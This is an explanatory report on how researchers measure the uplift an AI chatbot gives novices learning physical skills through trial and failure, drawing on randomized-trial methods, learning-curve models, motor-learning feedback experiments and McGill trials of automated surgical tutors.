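# Measuring AI uplift in physical skills learned through repeated failure and feedback

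## Uplift, learning curves and advice after failure

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than comparable people do without it. The term is most common in work on misuse, where the worry is that a model could help someone do harm they could not have done alone. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each promised to watch for some version of this risk, though their tasks and scoring differ too much to compare their results.

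Many of the skills at issue are physical, and people rarely learn a physical skill by reading about it once. They try, fail, work out what went wrong and try again. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answers questions and can usually look at photographs, might shorten that process by helping people work out why they failed. Researchers have to test whether it does, and the answer depends a good deal on what they measure and for how long.

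### How a trial estimates uplift

The standard method for measuring uplift is a randomized controlled trial. Researchers recruit people, often novices at the skill, and randomly assign each of them to work with the model or without it (the control arm). Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot probably differ from people who don't, in patience or ease with computers, and those differences alone could make one group do better than the other.

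Suppose each arm has 100 novices, and 30 succeed with the model against 20 without. The difference in success rates is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio, the model arm's success rate divided by the other arm's, is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. Both numbers are useful because the risk ratio would still be 1.5 if only 3 people had succeeded against 2, when one lucky participant could account for the whole effect. Even with 30 successes against 20, the usual 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, so the data are consistent with both no uplift and a doubled success rate.

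Vaccaro and colleagues propose this kind of ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift, partly because it lets researchers compare tasks scored in different units. When nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has given people an ability they lacked. That sign is unreliable when the control arm is small. If 3% of novices could do the task unaided, a control arm of 20 people would contain no successes more than half the time.

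The word "uplift" implies an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such trials, prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of running these trials. They call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of the studies find no gain. The term remains in use, so uplift is best understood as a quantity that can be zero or negative.

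The control arm usually has ordinary internet access, because a real malicious actor would have it too, so the trial measures what the model adds to search engines and instructional videos. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed similarly noted that programmers had autocomplete long before Copilot, so the gain from a coding assistant is always relative to some earlier tool. Keeping the control arm away from AI is also difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that participants can go home and use a commercial chatbot, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial generally can't get the drug. Such cheating would tend to hide uplift where it exists. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week laboratory trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues blocked language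 models on the control arm's devices and network.

A trial measures the users as well as the model. Some participants will ask poor questions and some will rarely open the chatbot, but they still count in the arm they were randomly assigned to. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the result as the combined effect of what the model can do and how well people can use it. So a small effect could mean that the model could not help much, or that novices did not know how to get the help it could give.

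### The attempt-and-advice loop

A model can help before anyone touches a tool, for instance by explaining the task or drawing up a plan. The help that matters most for skills learned through failure comes later. Take a beginner at a potter's wheel:

1. She tries to make a bowl.
2. The wall of the bowl slumps, so she can see that she has failed.
3. She describes the collapse to the model, or sends it a photograph.
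4. The model suggests a cause, such as too much water in the clay.
5. She makes another bowl with less water.

The loop then repeats. A potter in the control arm goes through the same loop, except that she uses a search engine to look up her failure and has to match it to a cause herself. The uplift from the loop is whatever the model adds at that matching step.

Advice after a failure can fail to add anything for several reasons. For example, a potter may report that the wall of her bowl collapsed but leave out that the clay was wobbling from the start, because she doesn't know that the wobble matters. A photograph might show more than she would think to mention, but it would show the bowl after the collapse, not her hands before it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the participants with model access never uploaded an image.

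The model may also misdiagnose a failure that the learner has reported accurately. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), which reports a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a related error from the preparations. Volunteers using a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio kept getting instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear with the model used in the pilot itself. A missing button is easy to notice, but if the model attributes a failed bowl to the water when the real problem is off-centre clay, the potter has no way of knowing and loses another bowl. When each attempt takes several days, such a mistake wastes a lot of time.

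Sometimes the advice is right but the learner doesn't yet have the physical skill to follow it. "Centre the clay before you raise the wall" is correct, but a beginner may need weeks of practice before she can do it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the learner describes the failure adequately 80% of the time, the model names the right cause 80% of the time, and the learner can carry out the fix 80% of the time, each independently of the others. All three steps would then succeed in about half of the rounds (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). A model that always named the right cause would raise that only to 0.64. This is one reason to doubt that a higher score on a diagnosis test will produce an equal gain in the physical task.

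### Three meanings of a shorter learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against attempts or practice time. *Learning Curve for Robotic Colorectal Surgery*, a review of how surgeons learn to operate with robots, describes a common pattern in which performance climbs steeply at first, then more slowly, and then reaches a plateau where further repetition adds little. When people say that a tool "shortens the learning curve", they may mean that learners reach a given standard in fewer attempts or in less time. People also often use the phrase when learners end up at a higher level, though that isn't really a shorter curve.

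A model can reduce the number of attempts a learner needs without saving her time. For example, a learner might need ten one-hour attempts on her own but only six with a model. If she spends an extra hour after each of the six reading the model's answers and asking more questions, she takes twelve hours instead of ten. Something like this may happen in practice, since participants in the Los Alamos pilot told Romero-Severson and colleagues that the model's long replies slowed them down. A model can also save time without reducing the number of attempts, if it only helps people start sooner.

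Neither gain guarantees a higher final level. A model might help beginners past the common early mistakes but not with the hard last part, so that both groups reach the same plateau and the group with the model reaches it sooner. The final level could even drop if learners rely on the advice and never learn to diagnose their own failures. Hong and colleagues found a broadly similar split. Participants with models succeeded at one task sooner and in fewer attempts, but the share who completed the whole core sequence did not rise.

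The most common measure, the share of people who have succeeded by the time the study ends, mixes the three meanings. In a simplified example where each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *p*, ignoring any improvement with practice, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the average number of attempts to a first success is 1/*p*. If *p* is 0.1 without the AI model and 0.2 with it, the AI model halves the average from ten attempts to five.

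| Attempts allowed | Success without model | Success with model | Difference | Risk ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 22 points | 1.8 |
| 6 | 47% | 74% | 27 points | 1.6 |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 11 points | 1.1 |

The model is equally useful in every row, but a researcher who stops after one attempt reports that it doubles the success rate, while one who stops after twenty reports almost no effect. The difference in success rates grows and then shrinks as people make more attempts. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts people had.

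Which meaning matters for misuse depends on what the person lacks. Someone with few materials can make only a few attempts, and someone who risks discovery while working has limited time. For a patient person with plenty of materials and time, what matters is whether they would ever succeed.

### Tacit knowledge

The idea that people cannot put some of their know-how into words goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can ride a bicycle or recognise a face without being able to state the rules they follow. The term tacit knowledge now covers both know-how that nobody can put into words and know-how that could be written down but hasn't been. The distinction matters for AI because a model trained largely on text has a better chance with the second kind.

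The best-known example of the idea in the study of science is *The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974). Collins followed physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The case suited him because a laser either worked or didn't, so success was easy to judge.

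Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had already been published. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or by taking in someone who had worked there. Even then, the first attempt after a visit often failed, and the builders went back with more questions. This is the same attempt-and-advice loop, except that the advice came from an experienced colleague instead of a chatbot.

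Much of the trouble was that the experts themselves did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory tried to follow them and found it impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins reckoned that talking to each other could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and concluded that nobody could act as a go-between without having the skill.

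A chatbot resembles that go-between, since it has read an enormous amount about lasers but has never built one. But the study is weaker evidence against chatbots than it first appears. Some of the missing knowledge was not tacit. The laboratories were competing, and one of the Canadians told Collins that a published article never contains enough for others to repeat the work. A fuller article could have supplied what was held back, and Collins mentions a later, unusually detailed one that an American laboratory was trying to follow, after first telephoning its authors to check the tolerances. He also conceded that a new experimental technique probably illustrated his thesis better than most cases would. And some of the help was given by telephone, in words alone, by people who could respond to a particular failure. A model can do that too, but it lacks their experience, and researchers disagree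 about how much that lack still protects against misuse.

### Proxy tasks

Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed, so they use a proxy task, which is harmless but seems to need similar skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues rank safety first among the qualities of a good proxy task and "resolution" second, meaning that few people in the control arm should be able to finish it. If nearly everyone succeeds unaided, as in the bottom row of the table above, there is little room to measure uplift. Their own task turned out to be too easy by this standard, although staff had also helped people who got stuck.

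This makes the studies less realistic. In the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, one expert on a cybersecurity study said that if the tasks are unrealistic, nobody should care about the uplift. Another warned that a null result on one route to harm is no evidence about untested routes. The students and paid volunteers who take part also don't have an attacker's motives or constraints. Text-only studies such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) include no hands-on work at all. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the eight-week trial, likens tests of knowledge to memorising a driver's manual.

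Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking a proxy by how well scores on it predict scores on similar tasks, and give an R² above 0.25 as an example of an acceptable result. That threshold is modest, since it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained. The check is also limited to tasks that are safe to run, so how well the proxy predicts performance on the dangerous task remains a guess. For skills learned through failure, that guess depends heavily on whether learners fail in the same way on both tasks. A proxy with quick and obvious failures will make a model's advice look more useful than it would be on a task where learners don't discover their mistakes until a week later.

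## Motor-learning experiments on feedback and practice

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have run experiments on how people learn movements. In most of them, an attempt takes a second or two and the learner hears the result almost at once, unlike in work whose failures only show up a week later. But the experimenter can control exactly what the learner hears after each attempt, then withdraw that feedback and measure how much skill remains.

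### The shape of the practice curve

The best-known formula for improvement with practice is the power law:

time = *a* × *n*^−*b*

Here *n* is the number of the attempt, *a* is the time the first attempt takes, and *b* sets how quickly the time falls. Suppose the first attempt takes 10 minutes and *b* is 0.3. The second attempt then takes 10 × 2^−0.3 ≈ 8.1 minutes, the tenth takes 5.0 and the hundredth takes 2.5. Every tenfold increase in practice halves the time, so the learner gets five minutes faster by the tenth attempt but only another two and a half minutes faster over the next ninety.

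The formula also shows how the length of a study can change its result. For example, one AI model might give the learner a head start worth five attempts, perhaps by explaining common beginners' mistakes, and add nothing after that. Another might not help on the first attempt but help the learner gain more from each later one, raising *b* from 0.3 to 0.4.

| Attempt | Minutes without a model | Minutes with the head start | Minutes with faster learning |
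| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A study that stopped after two attempts would find a large benefit from the first model and little from the second, but after fifty attempts the second model gives the larger benefit.

The main alternative to the power law is an exponential curve, time = *c* + *d* × e^(−*rn*), where *c* is the fastest time the learner can reach, *d* is the time that practice can save and *r* is the learning rate. Each attempt then removes the same share of the time still to be saved. On the power curve above, that share shrinks to about *b*/*n* at attempt *n*, which is 3% at the tenth attempt and 0.3% at the hundredth. An exponential learner gets close to their fastest time fairly soon, while a power-law learner keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

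Researchers long preferred the power law because it fitted their data well, but the data were usually averages over many people. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued in 2000 that the averaging itself had produced the power law, and that an exponential curve described individual learners better. Suppose two exponential learners both start 100 seconds above their fastest possible time, and one halves the excess with every attempt while the other cuts it by 10%. Their average excess falls by 30% with the first attempt, by 12% with the sixth and by 10% with the eleventh. The percentage shrinks because the fast learner soon has almost nothing left to gain, although neither person's own rate has changed. In a large group whose learning rates follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the average excess after *n* attempts is 1/(1 + *mn*) of its starting value. This is exactly a power function,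 even though each person's curve is exponential.

*Refining the Law of Practice*, a later paper by Evans and the same three researchers, points out that both formulas assume improvement slows steadily from the first attempt, which sometimes clearly isn't the case. In most of the kinds of task they analysed, the researchers found support for a delayed exponential, in which people improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

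These formulas describe how fast people respond, not whether a beginner ever gets a difficult procedure to work, so they may not apply to success rates. The averaging problem still applies. Suppose ten people each fail until something clicks and then succeed every time, and it clicks for one more person on each attempt. The group's success rate will climb smoothly from 10% to 100%, which would wrongly suggest that each person improved gradually. If success rates stay flat at first, a short study may also end before a helpful model has had any visible effect.

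### Performance in practice and lasting learning

Performance and learning can change independently. A learner who does well with a coach present may do badly the following week. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it, and learning as relatively permanent changes that support later use of the skill.

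The classic case of learning without visible improvement is a rat experiment that Tolman and Honzik published in 1930. They put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. The first group always found food at the end and made fewer and fewer errors. The second never found food and improved least. The third found no food until day 11 and did no better than the second up to then, but once it found food, its errors dropped almost immediately to about the level of the first group. These rats had been learning the maze all along, but without food they had no reason to avoid errors.

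A greater concern when testing an AI helper is that conditions that improve performance during practice can make it worse later. *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (Schmidt and Bjork, 1992) describes an experiment by Shea and Morgan in which people practised three rapid arm movements. Some finished all their attempts at one movement before starting the next, while others did the same number of attempts in random order. The first group was faster throughout practice, but ten days later the random-order group was faster, even when the test presented the movements one block at a time. An experiment by Landauer and Bjork on remembering names illustrates how large such a reversal can be. People who tested themselves on a name several times in immediate succession got about 95% right during practice and 33% half an hour later. Those who had four or five other items between tests got about 43%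 right during practice and 41% on the later test.

Learners are poor judges of how much they are learning. When Baddeley and Longman compared practice schedules for British postal workers learning to type postcodes, the workers learned least on the schedule they liked best. Participants' reports in an uplift study that a model helped them learn are therefore weak evidence that it did.

Schmidt and Bjork's remedy is a retention test. The researcher waits until temporary effects such as fatigue or encouragement have worn off, then tests both groups under the same conditions. If one group practised with a helper, either both groups have the helper during the test or neither does. A transfer test works the same way but uses a task that nobody practised. Catalano and Kleiner, for example, had people press a button when a simulated moving object reached a set point. Those who practised at a single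 speed were off by 38 milliseconds on average, against 52 for those who practised at four speeds. At speeds outside the practised range, the four-speed group was more accurate.

A comparison between people who still have a chatbot and people who never had one measures performance. To measure learning, researchers would have to take the chatbot away and test everyone again some days later, which uplift studies have generally not done.

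### Knowledge of results and knowledge of performance

Motor-learning researchers divide augmented feedback into two kinds. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988), a report for the US Army, defines knowledge of results as information given after an attempt about the learner's score on the task. Knowledge of performance is information about the movement that produced the score. A potter receives knowledge of results when she is told "the wall is four millimetres too thick on one side", and knowledge of performance when she is told "your left hand drifted outwards as you pulled up".

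Feedback on the movement is usually more useful than feedback on the result for deciding what to change, but a person or a device has to observe the movement. Automated surgical tutors do this with sensors. A chatbot that has only a photograph of the learner's bowl has to guess how the learner moved.

Most experiments on how often to give feedback used knowledge of results, typically a timing error in milliseconds that the learner could not have judged alone.

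### The guidance hypothesis

For decades the standard advice was to give learners as much feedback as possible, as soon as possible. In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed the evidence and noticed that almost all of it measured performance during practice, while learners were still getting feedback. The few experiments that later tested learners without feedback suggested the opposite. In two of them, people who had received their score on only 10% of attempts were less accurate during practice than people who received it every time, but more accurate on a later day without scores.

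Schmidt and Shapiro point out that those two experiments gave every group ten scores in total, so the 10% group made 100 attempts while the 100% group made ten. The extra practice could explain the whole result.

Salmoni and colleagues proposed what is now called the guidance hypothesis, which holds that feedback helps when learners use it to correct errors and harms them when they come to rely on it. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite, in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, inferred from it that more strongly guiding feedback should do more harm, and reported support for the hypothesis. Schmidt and Bjork list several ways the harm might arise. The feedback may become part of the task, so removing it disrupts the movement. Learners who always hear their score may not attend to how the movement felt, and so never learn to detect their own errors. Or they may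 adjust after every small error and never settle on a stable movement.

Schmidt and Shapiro tested the idea with the amount of practice held equal. They asked 48 students to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. One group of 16 made 102 attempts and heard its time after each. A second group made 102 attempts but heard its time after every third one. The last group made 34 attempts with feedback after each, to match the second group's total amount of feedback. The second group made somewhat larger errors during practice. Two days later, without feedback, its errors were slightly smaller than those of the other groups, but the difference was far from statistically significant. Schmidt and Shapiro nonetheless concluded from their experiments as a whole that frequent feedback may lead to over-reliance.

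Winstein and Schmidt reported clearer results in 1990. One group received feedback after every attempt. The other received it after half of them, on a "faded" schedule that started with feedback every time and gradually withdrew it. According to Schmidt and Bjork, the two groups did about equally well in practice. The faded group did better on retention tests after ten minutes and after two days, with a larger lead at two days. In one experiment the retention test included no feedback, which might have favoured people used to performing without it. In another, people received feedback on every attempt of the test, and the faded group still did better.

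This is decent evidence for fading feedback out, but a faded schedule both reduces the total feedback and gives most of it early, so the comparison can't show which of the two helped. Not every experiment in the 1990 paper supported fading. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list its first experiment among several in which constant feedback did not harm learning. Some later accounts describe a clearer contrast between practice and retention than Schmidt, who ran the study, reported. Reid and Bolton Swafford (2020), in *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Acquisition of Skills in Rats*, write that practice with 50% feedback improved retention "even though performance during acquisition suffered", while Schmidt had described the groups as essentially similar during practice.

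In an experiment published in 1989, Schmidt and three colleagues found a stronger reversal. Learners received a graph of their errors after every attempt, every five attempts or every fifteen. The less often they saw the graph, the worse they did in practice and the better they did two days later.

Other experiments suggest that the answer depends on the skill. Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), in *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, had people make slalom movements on a ski simulator and found an advantage for frequent feedback. *Reducing Knowledge of Results about Relative versus Absolute Timing* followed up earlier signs that less feedback helps people learn a movement's rhythm but hinders them in learning its overall speed. The amount of practice may matter too. Krause, Agethen and Zobe (2017), in *Error Feedback Frequency Affects Automaticity But Not Accuracy and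 Consistency*, found that after extensive practice, feedback frequency affected how automatic the movement had become, but they found no effect on how accurate or consistent it was.

### Later meta-analyses

Most of these experiments were small, and a field that mainly publishes positive results can accumulate many of them by chance. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found that giving feedback less often had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or at a delayed test. They also found no significant change in the effect between those points, although the guidance hypothesis predicts one.

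A pre-registered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, quantified the comparison using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Reduced feedback had an advantage of 0.06 on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The advantage was larger on delayed tests, as predicted, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (*p* = 0.47). Of the 74 eligible articles, only 37 studies yielded usable data. The two meta-analyses presumably share many experiments, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

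Both analyses show that the experiments were far too small to tell whether there is an effect. If the true advantage is 0.21, a study needs about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 2021 analysis covered 75 comparisons with about 30 people in each. With 15 or 16 people per group, a study has less than a 10% chance of detecting the effect, and its result reaches significance only when the observed difference is at least about 0.7, more than three times the assumed true value. Published significant results from such small experiments will therefore nearly always exaggerate the effect, even if it is real.

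Other advice about practice has similar problems. One popular recommendation is to concentrate on the effect of a movement, such as the path of the golf club, rather than on one's own arms. Seven earlier meta-analyses and similar reviews all found this "external focus" superior. *Reporting bias, not external focus*, a reanalysis by McKay, Corson and colleagues accepted by *Psychological Bulletin*, attributes the apparent advantage to selective reporting. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2022) re-examined studies of practice methods meant to work by raising motivation and estimated that the average study had a statistical power of 6%. A study of a useless method has a 5% chance of a significant result at the usual threshold, so the average study could barely distinguish a method that works from one that doesn't.

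The guidance hypothesis is still a reasonable guess about why the benefits of help might not last. However, it is much less well established than its place in textbooks implies, and everyday stories about people who can't perform without their coach probably make it seem better supported than it is.

### Learning from errors

If people learn physical skills by failing, a helper that prevents failures might also prevent learning. Researchers have tested a similar idea by comparing ordinary practice with "errorless" practice, which keeps mistakes rare by starting with an easy version of the task and gradually making it harder. For instance, a golfer might start by putting from right beside the hole.

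*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (Wong, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) combined 31 experiments with 1,509 participants. Overall, errorless and error-filled practice led to nearly the same success rates (*g* = 0.05). Errorless practice had a large average advantage (*g* = 0.85) in accuracy, meaning how far an attempt fell from the target, with significant benefits among children and people with impairments. Among adults aged 18 to 32, there was no significant difference in either success rates or accuracy. Wong and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low, and they left out transfer tests.

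There is no good evidence that healthy young adults learn a movement better by making more mistakes or by avoiding them. A model that helps someone avoid a few failures would save time and materials, and the person might end up about as skilled as she would have been otherwise.

Research on "productive failure" seems to contradict this, but it is mostly about concepts in subjects such as mathematics. The term comes from the education researcher Manu Kapur, who has students struggle with a problem before anyone teaches them how to solve it. A 2021 meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur found that students who struggled first understood the material better, on average, than students who had the lesson first. A failed attempt in these subjects can show students what they don't understand and prepare them for the explanation, but a failed movement may not do that, especially if the learner can't tell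 what went wrong.

The nearest physical parallel that Schmidt and Bjork describe is a 1983 experiment by Hagman on positioning the arm. Some people felt the correct position once and then tried four times to reproduce it. Others moved four times to a physical stop that marked it. The first group remembered the position better. This suggests that attempting a movement before getting help has some value, but positioning an arm is far simpler than carrying out a procedure with many steps, any of which might have caused the failure.

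### Predictions for a helper that answers in words

The safest prediction is that feedback will improve performance while it is available. Schmidt and Shapiro call the literature "remarkably consistent" on this for simple tasks, and later criticism mostly concerns performance after the feedback is removed. A chatbot's diagnosis may be wrong, however, and these experiments can't be used to estimate how much harm that would do, because their feedback was always correct.

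Chatbot advice also differs in content from the feedback in these experiments. The students with the slide could not have known without feedback that they were 40 milliseconds late. A potter can see that her bowl has collapsed, but she may not know why. If she became dependent on a model, she would fail to learn to diagnose the problem herself, and experiments on timing errors provide little evidence about how quickly people gain or lose that skill.

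Most people would not use a chatbot after every attempt, even though they could. A potter, for example, has to wash her hands, describe the problem and read the reply, so she will probably ask only when a failure puzzles her. She therefore gets less feedback, on a schedule she chooses. Some researchers have argued that such control helps people learn, because they can ask when they most need to. McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) estimated the benefit of letting learners control their practice at only *g* = 0.11 after correcting for selective publication, and judged it indistinguishable from zero across all their analyses. St Germain and colleagues (2023), in *Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, reached a similar conclusion about feedback. Choosing when to ask may still help when the answer is a diagnosis rather than a number, but the existing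 experiments don't show this.

Getting help in words could itself be a drawback. Part of the case for errorless practice is that people who make few mistakes build up fewer explicit rules and adjust their movements less consciously, which leaves more working memory free. A chatbot supplies many explicit rules. On this theory, a learner trying to remember six pieces of advice might move worse than one with none, at least when she also has to attend to something else. The weak results for young adults are a reason not to rely much on this theory. The drawback would also matter less for slow work, where people can stop and reread their instructions.

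Dependence on the model matters only if the person may have to perform the skill without it. Schmidt and Bjork argue that trainers should judge practice by the performance they eventually want. A test with the model is therefore appropriate for someone who can consult it throughout the task, and a test without it would understate the risk. The test without the model is appropriate if the person might lose access or has to act too quickly to consult it. A trial could cover both cases by testing both arms twice, once with the model and once without, in random order and some days after practice ends. If dependence is as weak as the feedback experiments suggest, at around a fifth of a standard deviation, detecting it would take roughly 700 participants.

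## Surgical simulation trials of automated tutors

Most of the feedback experiments used a single movement lasting a second or two. Surgical researchers have tested automated feedback on longer tasks, where a learner handles two instruments for several minutes and can fail in several ways at once. Unlike a chatbot, their tutoring software scores the learner's movements from sensor data and returns a correction, so the learner never has to describe what went wrong.

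Surgery is a useful source of evidence because surgeons already measure how people learn it. A clumsy operation can injure a patient, so teachers have a strong reason to score trainees and let them make their early mistakes on a simulator. Surgeons also routinely chart how their results change from case to case.

### Cumulative sum charts

A common way to track one person's progress is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. An assessor chooses an acceptable failure rate, *p*₀. The chart starts at zero, rises by 1 − *p*₀ after each failure and falls by *p*₀ after each success.

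Suppose the acceptable rate is 20%. Each failure then adds 0.8 and each success subtracts 0.2, so it takes four successes to cancel one failure. A trainee who fails on attempts 1, 2, 4 and 7 gets this chart:

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
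| Running total | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The total climbs while the trainee fails more than 20% of the time and falls once she fails less often. Assessors often read the peak, here at attempt 7, as the point where she reached the standard. The fall after the peak could still be luck, since a trainee whose true failure rate is 40% will get five successes in a row about 8% of the time. In formal versions of the chart, assessors therefore set a limit in advance and draw a conclusion only when the total crosses it.

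Surgeons also use a version for operating times, which adds up the differences between each operation's time and the surgeon's own average. The total always ends at zero, so it peaks along the way for any surgeon who steadily got faster, even one who is still slow at the end. Saying that a learning curve lasted 25 operations means little unless the reader knows what standard the surgeon had to meet.

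A CUSUM chart follows one person, so it avoids the false smoothness that comes from averaging many learners. But it requires many attempts, and the main trials of automated tutors gave each student only six or seven. Those trials compare group averages instead.

### How the tutors turn movement into a correction

Most of the relevant trials come from one laboratory at McGill University in Montreal. Its students practise on NeuroVR, a virtual-reality brain surgery simulator whose handles push back as real tissue would. They have to remove a tumour with as little bleeding as possible and without damaging the healthy brain around it. They use an aspirator in the dominant hand to suck the tumour away, and bipolar forceps in the other to lift tissue and seal bleeding vessels. The simulator records the activity of both instruments 50 times a second.

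The laboratory's earlier tutor, the Virtual Operative Assistant (VOA), gives feedback between attempts. Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* that it reduces each recording to four measures: average bleeding rate, greatest force on the forceps, average distance between the two instrument tips and average acceleration of the forceps. A support vector machine, an algorithm that learns the boundary between two groups of examples, then classifies the student as an expert or a novice. The first two measures concern safety, and the student must reach expert level on both before VOA moves on to the others. VOA shows her an automated lesson on any measure where she still counts as a novice.

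*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) describes the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), which works while the student is operating. It consists of six neural networks suited to time-series data. One of them rates the student's skill every 0.2 seconds, from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). A five-minute attempt produces about 1,500 ratings, and their average is the student's score.

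The other five networks cover the risk of bleeding, the risk to healthy tissue, the force on each of the two instruments and how the student uses them together. Each predicts what an expert would be doing at that moment. If the student stays more than one standard deviation away from the prediction for at least a second, ICEMS plays one of six recorded instructions. For example, suppose the predicted expert force for the forceps is 0.30 newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A student who applies 0.40 newtons for a full second will hear an instruction to use less force.

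Both tutors assess a movement by how closely it resembles an expert's, and neither identifies why a particular student is pressing too hard. A chatbot normally lacks both sensor data and expert recordings for comparison, but it can explain a correction in more than six ways.

### Ratings by people

Human assessors usually rate surgical skill using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS). They watch an operation and score qualities such as respect for tissue, instrument handling and economy of movement. The McGill researchers used a seven-point version, and their assessors rated videos without knowing how each student had trained.

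The consistency of such ratings has varied. Before the 2022 trial, two residents who had practised with the scale reached an agreement of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. In the 2024 trial, the correlation between the two raters' rankings was only 0.26, and they gave the same mark hardly more often than expected by chance.

The raters' average also had a correlation of only 0.22 with the ICEMS score. Each score therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other, and a student's ICEMS score is a poor predictor of how a surgeon would rate her. Yilmaz and colleagues suggested that the two scores might be interchangeable because the correlation was statistically significant, but it is too weak to support that. The trials' results therefore depend a good deal on which score one uses.

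### The McGill trials

For the 2022 trial, Fazlollahi and colleagues recruited 70 students with no surgical experience, all in the first two years of medical school or the year before it. In a single visit of about 75 minutes, each student made five five-minute practice attempts and then one 13-minute attempt at a more realistic operation. After each practice attempt, 23 students received feedback from VOA and 24 from a senior neurosurgery resident watching their screen remotely. The other 23 were told only to reflect and set themselves goals.

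All three groups began with average ICEMS scores between −0.60 and −0.53. By the fifth attempt, the VOA group had reached 0.14, while the instructor group (−0.62) and the no-feedback group (−0.56) had not improved. More than half of the VOA group's gain came after the first round of feedback, and its scores levelled off after the third. On the realistic operation, the VOA group still scored 0.53 higher than the instructor group and 0.49 higher than the no-feedback group.

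Part of the gap probably comes from the trial's design, since an hour with a neurosurgery resident would normally teach students something. The residents taught over a video link from a script and a fixed list of suggestions. They also didn't know which measurements counted, whereas VOA taught four measurements closely related to the ones ICEMS uses. The VOA group also improved on eight ICEMS measurements that VOA had not taught, so it learned more than how to do well on those four. Human raters saw a much smaller difference between the groups, giving the VOA group 4.63 and the instructor group 4.40. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.59 to 1.06, which is too wide to show either that the AI tutor was better or that the two were equally good.

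The trial by Yilmaz and colleagues was fairer to the human teachers. Its 97 medical students each attended one 90-minute visit and again made five practice attempts and one realistic one. From the second attempt on, one group heard instructions from ICEMS as they worked, and another had a neurosurgery resident beside them. Both groups also received feedback between attempts, which for the ICEMS group included ten-second clips of their own errors. The third group got no live help but saw their scores on five measurements next to expert benchmarks.

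The students with a resident improved fastest, gaining 0.25 by their second attempt, but by the fifth their scores had fallen and were no longer significantly above their starting level. The ICEMS group kept improving, and on the fifth attempt it scored 0.33 higher than the resident's group and 0.27 higher than the scores-only group. In the realistic operation, which everyone did without feedback, the three groups' ICEMS scores no longer differed significantly.

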